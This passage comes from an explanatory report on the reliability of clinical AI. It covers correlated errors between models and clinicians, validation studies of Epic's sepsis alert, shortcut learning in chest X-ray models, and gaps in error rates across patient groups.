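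The test also needs a large sample. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. An audit of 1,000 cases would contain only about seven shared errors, too few to show that the true rate is below the limit. A small audit can therefore reveal heavy overlap, but it can almost never show that there is none. Few hospitals could establish the right answer in 20,000 cases.

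The audit would also have to continue after deployment. A new version of the model might make fewer errors overall, but more of the remaining ones could be on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift, and they recommend a fresh audit after every major change. They know of no published audit of this kind that uses a hospital's own cases, so the proposal remains untested.

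### One model in a hundred hospitals

One program often serves many hospitals, as the sepsis alert in Epic's medical records software did in the United States. If that program has a flaw, the same kind of error occurs in all of them.

Suppose 100 hospitals each see 10,000 patients a year, and their doctors misjudge 5% of them. The hospitals' errors are independent, so a bad year in one tends to cancel out a good year in another. All the hospitals could switch to a model that usually misjudges only 4%, but each year there is a one-in-100 chance that a flaw raises its error rate to 24% everywhere. A change in how scanners process images could have this effect.

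| Patients misjudged per year | Normal year | Year with the flaw | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Shared model | 40,000 | 240,000 | 42,000 |

The model's average error is 4.2%, so over a long period it harms fewer patients than the doctors would if the errors are equally serious. In its worst year, it misjudges almost five times as many patients as the doctors would. The harm that year could also be out of proportion to the number of errors. A hospital with a sudden run of misdiagnosed patients can normally send some of them elsewhere, but its neighbours would have the same problem, and patients who went there for a second opinion would get the same diagnosis.

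The conclusion also depends on how likely the flaw is to appear each year. If the chance were more than one in 20, the model would be worse than the doctors even on average. A trial could not measure this chance, because in a normal year it would find an error rate of 4% regardless.

Human errors are not independent across hospitals either, so the example favors the doctors. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so they can all be wrong about the same disease for years.

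*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make outcomes worse even when it works as intended. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

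The theorem assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. It also assumes that the firm that chooses later does better when the earlier firm has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would make better hires if both used human evaluators. When they share the algorithm's ranking, the later firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent evaluator would reassess all the remaining candidates.

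The theorem does not carry over directly to diagnosis, because hospitals don't compete for a limited number of correct diagnoses. But patients still benefit from an independent second opinion, which they lose if every hospital in the region uses the same software.

### Different products with the same weaknesses

Hospitals could try to avoid this by buying from different companies, but how much that helps depends on how different the products are. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. They measured shared failures by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent.

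On three datasets commonly used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased the overlap in errors. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model produced more overlap than adjusting the whole model.

Shared data can cause shared errors. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with it, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. Every model trained on a sample without such patients would lack the same information, yet all of them could still have excellent average error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) uses this kind of gap to show that the only general remedy for it is more data.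 But some errors come from random choices made during training, and the paper shows that certain learning methods can reduce these by producing several models from the same data that rarely all fail on the same case.

Errors can overlap heavily in commercial AI products. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. All eleven datasets in the study showed the same tendency.

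Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two board-certified dermatologists at judging whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, using biopsy results as the correct answers. Both pairs erred together more often than independent readers would, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. This suggests that a second dermatologist is not necessarily a more independent check than a second model.

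The overlap between the two models' errors varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors did not vary significantly with skin tone. With only two models and two dermatologists, the study can't show whether other products or doctors would follow the same pattern.

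Newer language models also often make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

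These were general knowledge questions, and some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using one language model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If models keep becoming more accurate and more alike, adding a second model will protect a hospital less than that model's accuracy suggests.

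### Correcting a shared flaw everywhere at once

A developer who finds a flaw in shared software can correct it everywhere at once, whereas persuading thousands of doctors to abandon a mistaken habit can take years. If the developer in the example of the 100 hospitals finds and repairs the flaw after one month, the model's error for that year is 5.7%, only slightly worse than the doctors' 5%. With repairs that fast, the worst year is no longer a strong argument against the model.

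However, an update reduces the errors that all systems share only if it fixes cases the other systems also get wrong. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems over three years and found that, when one improved, such cases made up 27% of those on which it could have improved but only 10% of its actual improvements. Between 2020 and 2021, an Amazon system that classifies the sentiment of text began to get 78 of these cases right. It also began to get 78 others wrong that the remaining systems already failed on, so the number of cases that every system got wrong stayed the same. These were general updates, and a developer who knows about a particular flaw can target it directly. But an update sent to every hospital can also introduce a new flaw in all of them.

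A shared flaw is also harder to notice than a rise in mistakes by doctors at one hospital. The doctors' mistakes make that hospital's results look worse than its neighbours', but a shared flaw raises the error everywhere, so no hospital stands out. To detect it, hospitals could have clinicians judge a random sample of cases without the AI, then check the clinicians' and the AI's judgments against the patients' final diagnoses. For a flaw as large as the one in the example, 100 cases would be enough, because the model would get about 24 wrong rather than 4.

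A flaw that affects few patients is much harder to detect. If the model's error rises from 4% to 24% only in a group that makes up 1% of patients, its overall error rises from 4.0% to 4.2%. Detecting that difference reliably would take a random sample of tens of thousands of cases. Testing 100 patients from the affected group would reveal the flaw, but someone would have to suspect that group first.

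## Sepsis alerts and systematic errors

The first sepsis alert in Epic's medical records software had a flaw that most affected patients whose doctors did not yet suspect sepsis, who are the people an alert is meant to help. Hundreds of hospitals used the alert for years before anyone showed that it had this flaw.

The alert's failures were largely systematic errors, meaning mistakes that a model repeats whenever the same kind of case or condition occurs. A tired nurse who overlooks one case of sepsis may well catch the next, but a model that gives low scores to a certain kind of patient will do so every time.

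### From the patient's record to the nurse

Sepsis is an out-of-control response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that about 48.9 million people a year develop it and 11 million die. The early signs are vague, and many patients with an ordinary infection have them too.

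Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, which work better the earlier they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay is associated with a 4% relative increase in mortality, so a 10% risk of dying becomes about 10.4%. These increases add up over six or eight hours, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious.

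Every 15 or 20 minutes, sepsis alert software uses the vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and nurses' assessments in a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means more risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the first time a patient's score passes it, a message appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. Someone then has to look at the patient and decide whether to order tests or treatment. The alert can save time only if it arrives before that person would have acted without it.

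### The Michigan validation of 2021

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

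At the hospital's threshold, the model alerted in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and found 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missing 1,709. This means 12% of alerts were right, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Finding one case that would begin within the next four hours would take 109 assessments, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

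Eight assessments to find one case of sepsis might be worthwhile if doctors would otherwise have missed it, but only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the alerts flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. The alerts would therefore identify one patient whose treatment was late for every 38 stays with an alert (6,971 divided by 183).

Healthcare Innovation also reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. We can use that figure to sort all the sepsis cases by what the model and the doctors did.

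| | Model alerted | Model did not alert | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics on time | 660 | about 1,025 | about 1,685 |
| Antibiotics late or never | 183 | about 684 | about 867 |

The model found 39% of the sepsis patients whom doctors were treating on time, but only 21% of the others, who needed the alerts more. More than a quarter of the sepsis patients were neither treated on time nor found by the model. The audit proposed by Amoei and colleagues would look for this overlap between human and machine errors.

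The 183 is only a rough measure of benefit. Staff might have ignored some of those alerts, but an alert could also have brought treatment forward for some of the 660, even though their antibiotics counted as timely.

Epic's sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. The average AUC across the studies of the sepsis model was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model adapts to each hospital.

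### Learning from billing codes

A developer trains a sepsis model on past patients, each labeled as having had sepsis or not. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took these labels from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's words, the company built the model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians".

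Clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised has no billing code for it, so that patient is labelled sepsis-free in the training data, and the model learns to give low scores to similar patients. Testing on records labelled the same way would not reveal this error. Suppose doctors recognise 80 of 100 cases and a model flags exactly those 80. Its sensitivity would be 100% measured against the billing codes but 80% measured against the actual cases, and it would have found none of the cases that the doctors missed.

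Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and no definition is universally accepted. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and scored the results against three common definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

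Epic trained the second version, released in 2022, on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. This is an improvement, but Sepsis-3 still depends partly on what doctors do. A patient counts as having sepsis only if they show signs of organ damage and somebody has ordered both antibiotics and a culture, which tests for infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that their study therefore leaves out any sepsis that doctors never treated. Physicians could catch more of these cases by reviewing the records by hand, but this is slow for tens of thousands of patients.

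### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

The first version also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Once the orders enter the record, the score rises and the alert goes off. This counts as predicting sepsis, sometimes hours before the patient meets the formal definition, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict.

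Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this. They calculated the model's accuracy in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The first used every score up to discharge. The second, which is the usual method, used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The third used only scores from before a doctor had ordered any test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis.

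| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the definition was met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last method, about 5% of the model's alerts were right, no better than picking patients at random. This didn't show up with the usual method because, in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the definition.

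The model might have done badly early in a stay partly because the record contains less information then. Whatever the reason, an alert that is no better than chance can't help a nurse at that stage.

Warnings also came late at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. A study of five hospitals described by TechTarget compared Epic's model with three older checklists that score a few vital signs and test results. Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds, but it was slower and missed more cases.

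The second version does much better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 visits in four US health systems after each had adopted it. When they counted only scores from before any order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

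Some leakage may remain. In the Mass General Brigham study, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall, and it did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after orders for cultures or antibiotics. When they excluded scores from after the first lactate order, it fell to 0.75, which is still well above chance.

Hospitals have been slow to switch. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

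### One model, different hospitals

A model can also make errors because patients or routines differ from those in its training data. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals. The model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to identify in people who are already very sick.

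Epic designed the second version to train on each hospital's past patients, and all four systems in Wong and colleagues' study did this before turning it on. The results still varied widely. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases. The last row below treats patients the study had to exclude as if the model had missed them.

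| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share found, counting those left out | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A score means little without the hospital's alert threshold. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems. If the Michigan hospital used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many cases that its own threshold catches, even though the software is the same.

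The patients left out were those who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before their blood count was ready. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on first-hour scores calculated without a blood count. Many of these patients may have been so ill that staff needed no alert. But their number depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works, so a busy hospital with a slow laboratory would get less from the model, and the model's AUC would not reflect this.

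Some models do perform well outside the health system that built them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. But sepsis tends to be easier to predict in emergency departments. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

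### Drift over time

A model that suits a hospital at first may stop suiting it as patients and medical practice change. Epic trained the first version of its sepsis model on data from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hospitals were still using it ten years later. Meanwhile, US regulators had begun to judge hospitals on how quickly they treat sepsis. If doctors respond by ordering antibiotics earlier and for more patients, an antibiotic order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis than it was in the training data.

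Drift can also be sudden. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis alert because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had caused a surge of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021). The model had been trained on data without COVID-19 patients, so it could easily mistake their fever and fast breathing for sepsis.

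The alert can also change the data later used to judge it. A nurse sees an alert and tells the doctor, who orders a culture and antibiotics to be safe. Those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert counts as correct even if the patient only had a mild infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they think the effect was small because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using the first version.

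Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by using shadow deployment, so no clinician could act on the scores. They found no drift, but their study lasted only six months. Few validations last long enough to detect a slow decline.

### One alert per patient, or hundreds of scores

A patient who stays in hospital for a week receives more than 600 scores. Most validations reduce these to one result per stay by taking the highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with prediction-level evaluation, which is closer to a nurse's experience. The study used 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals and the second version of Epic's model, without local training.

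When the researchers evaluated the model by hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alarms for each true one. When they instead checked whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

Part of the gap comes from how the first method treats the two groups. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also went home much sooner, typically after less than five hours, which left less time for a false alarm. The hourly method has weaknesses too. Its results depend on the chosen time window, and it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even though that alert might be useful.

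Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the total in their data. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis have often set off a false alarm earlier. If a nurse dismisses an alert at noon and the patient deteriorates at five, the software can't send another alert until eight.

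If alerts are not muted, staff can stop responding to them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model.

### Whether alerts save lives

None of these validations measured whether alerts helped patients live longer. The studies that did had more encouraging results than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

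COMPOSER is a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, where Boussina and colleagues studied its use in two emergency departments. If a patient's data are unlike anything in the training set, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, which avoids many false alarms. Alerts go to the nurse, who has to choose a response, such as suspecting no infection or notifying a doctor immediately. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month and chose to notify a doctor in response to more than half of them.

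The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical forecast based on the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert, so the estimated benefit was 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives.

That estimate depends heavily on the forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, and it actually fell by 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the estimated reduction comes from a forecast rise that did not happen. The forecast adjusted for seasons and for how ill patients were, and it may be right, but the study had no hospital without the alert to check it against. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poor patients. The study also did not follow patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they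 did not need.

A larger study evaluated TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

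The 2026 commentary calls this a trial, but nobody assigned patients to an early or late response. Clinicians may confirm alerts sooner when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival regardless of the software. The study also compared alerts that clinicians confirmed with alerts they didn't, so it can't show how patients would have done without TREWS.

Randomised trials avoid these problems, but most are small, and *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* describes their results as mixed. Boussina and colleagues cite one with 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths. They also cite a small single-centre trial in which patients whose clinicians received Epic's score spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Even a weak model may have helped there by prompting staff to act. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning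 Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial in a Thai emergency department in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when a machine-learning alert was used, compared with about 60% under usual care.

Children's hospitals have seen a similar pattern. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a commercial model performed worse in two emergency departments than its maker had claimed. After the departments introduced it, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance.

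The strongest evidence that an alert can save lives comes from SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began with the alert running but hidden. Every two months, it became visible in five more wards, in random order, until all had it. The alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

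*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 60,055 patients in which fewer died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the sepsis alert. The relative reduction was about 15% after adjustment. Because of the trial's design, patients with the alert were admitted later on average than patients without it. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic changed conditions between the earlier and later periods, and the result depends on how well the analysis corrected for that.

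SCREEN tested an alert based on qSOFA rather than AI. qSOFA is a rule that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and Wong and colleagues consider it less accurate than Epic's second version. If this cruder rule reduced deaths, it is reasonable to hope that a better model with an equally well organised response might reduce them further. But no trial of similar size has tested Epic's second version, and the study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to measure mortality.

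### Chest drains and hospital markers

Models that read X-rays can make the same mistake as Epic's first version did with antibiotics. When air leaks into the space around a lung, the lung can collapse, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors treat it by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall. An X-ray taken afterwards is still labelled "pneumothorax", but it also shows the drain, which is easier to spot than a thin rim of air.

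In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues trained a model on a large public collection of chest X-rays in which about 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected its performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. It did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed pneumothorax is most dangerous.

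Other X-ray models have relied on a different misleading clue, the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on images from two US institutions. At one, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and at the other about 1%. Ranking the combined images by institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. The model could tell the institutions apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third.

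Recent work still finds faults of this kind. Hill, Koback and Schilling showed in December 2024 that a model could predict from knee X-rays, somewhat better than chance, whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. Knees don't reveal this, so the model must have used something correlated with it, such as the clinic or the make of the scanner. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues gave leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5, questions about medical images without the images. The models still often chose the correct answer, which they could only have got from the wording of the question or from memory.

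These studies don't show that the X-ray software now on sale has the same weakness. A hospital can test for known clues. To test for reliance on chest drains, it would measure sensitivity only on patients with an untreated pneumothorax. For hospital markers, it could crop the edges of the images and see whether the scores change. Unknown clues are harder to rule out. Testing at a hospital that contributed no training data will expose some of them, but not those that are common everywhere, such as chest drains.

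## How errors are spread across patient groups

Suppose doctors misjudge 10% of patients in every group. Nine-tenths of patients resemble the people in an AI's training data, and the AI misjudges 6% of them and 16% of the rest. Its average error rate is 7%, lower than the doctors'. Among 10,000 patients, it makes 360 fewer errors than the doctors in the large group and 60 more in the small group, whose members are 60% more likely to be misjudged by the AI than by a doctor.

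An overall figure can hide much larger gaps. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to the same group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

The lowest sensitivity a program could have for one group depends on its overall sensitivity and the group's share of the patients who have the disease. Published sensitivity figures for Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays, average 84%, and women make up 47% of the patients on average. If women make up the same share of patients with the disease, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of those patients, it could be zero. Real gaps are almost certainly smaller, but hospitals can rarely check. Of 545 studies that tested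 radiology products on the market, only 77 reported both the size of a sex, age or race group and the product's results for that group. Only eight did so for race.

### Why a model does worse for some groups

One cause is a shortage of examples. Oakden-Rayner points out in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021) that a collection of several hundred thousand images may contain only tens or hundreds of cases of a particular disease, mainly of its most common variants. Screening finds breast cancer in 0.3% to 0.7% of women, so 100,000 mammograms might contain 500 cancers. A group that makes up a tenth of the women would account for about 50 of them.

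The labels can also carry past mistakes into the model, as billing codes did in Epic's first sepsis alert. Software usually extracts the labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists have often missed disease in one group, the model learns to miss it too. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that a model could amplify this bias.

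A single decision threshold can cause a gap in error rates between groups even when a model is equally good at telling sick from healthy in each one. Disease rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, a large collection of X-rays from Stanford, 15.4% of older patients and 10.3% of younger ones had an enlarged heart, according to *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025). A model that has learned such a difference may give everyone in the group with less disease a lower score. In the table's invented example, scores in group B are 5 points lower throughout, and the hospital flags anyone who scores above 50.

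| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, sick patients | 60 | 55 |
| Average score, healthy patients | 40 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sick patients missed | 16% | 31% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 7% |

The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The model misses almost twice as many sick patients in group B as in the other group. Lowering group B's threshold to 45 would make the error rates the same in both groups without retraining the model.

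Users can accidentally introduce a gap like this by including a few solved cases in their instructions to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found that the models picked up from these examples how common a disease was in each group. The models' performance still differed between groups after the researchers controlled for this.

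The groups a model fails may be defined by disease subtype rather than demographics. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. If the test data include only the broad label, a model can do well on the common subtypes and badly on a rare one without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose chest drain study appeared in the previous section, call this hidden stratification and found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They describe three ways to look for it: labelling the subtypes in the test data, having an expert review the errors for patterns, or using an algorithm to sort the images into clusters and comparing the results.

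Checking only sex and age can miss gaps between other patient groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports no difference by sex or age in the models it tested, after correcting for multiple comparisons. But a simple classifier trained on the internal state of one of them, MedGemma, detected a collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.82 across all cases and 0.63 in patients without a visible chest drain. The gap was about as large in two other models. Only 92 patients had no visible drain, and such a classifier shows what information a model holds, not whether the model uses it.

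### Chest X-ray models and missed disease

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three US collections. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model labels as having no finding. They had race and insurance data for only one collection, MIMIC-CXR, which came from a Boston hospital. In that collection, the models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Underdiagnosis was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the models missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in white women.

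The same groups had fewer false alarms. Poorer images or chance would tend to raise both kinds of error, so the models leaned towards labelling these patients healthy, much as in group B above. The pattern was different in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 fared worst, although the result for the over-80s rests on few images.

Whether an AI would make errors more unequal between patient groups depends on how unequal doctors' errors already are, and few studies measure this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their written reports, with three board-certified radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model matched or beat the radiologists on three findings, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.94.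 But its rate of missed disease differed more than the radiologists' did between women and men, young and old patients, and Black and white patients.

This is the most direct evidence that replacing doctors could widen gaps, but it is limited. Black patients account for about 5% of the Stanford collection. If the test set has a similar mix, it contains about 36 X-rays of Black patients, and only some of those show any given finding. The model also used one threshold for everybody, so adjusting it by group might have removed part of the gap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study included few radiologists.

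The model's errors also varied widely between groups on 39,053 Spanish X-rays. Among 48 findings that it detected reasonably well, the share of cases missed differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. Some of the age gaps must reflect small numbers of cases. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the gap was 100 points, but the collection had only 163 such cases.

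A much larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), explains some of these results. It tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine existing image-processing systems with 13 findings. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the models had a significant difference in AUC or sensitivity between racial groups. However, 107 models had a significant gap in false alarms at the Boston hospital, with a median of 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in the worst-off group than in the best-off one. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant gap, with a median of 6.

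When the researchers pooled the hospitals, the median gap was 21 per 100. All the Hispanic patients in the test came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so some of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) likewise notes that underdiagnosis of Black patients tends to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

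Lotfinia and colleagues do not claim that the models serve every race equally well. In Boston, their test could typically detect a difference in AUC only if it was larger than about 0.08. Yet their results suggest that collecting more images is not always the remedy. They built another 299 models, some pretrained on racially balanced data, and the pattern was the same. By contrast, AUC still differed significantly between age groups within hospitals for 64 of the 117 models. For the age groups with lower AUC, a hospital would need a better model rather than a new threshold.

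The evidence on sex is mixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women on the Stanford X-rays, about two-thirds of which are of men. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models on the same collection and found no significant difference in AUC by sex in any of them. The first result comes from a single model, so the second is better evidence about models in general, but the particular model a hospital buys could still perform worse for one sex.

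### Rare findings

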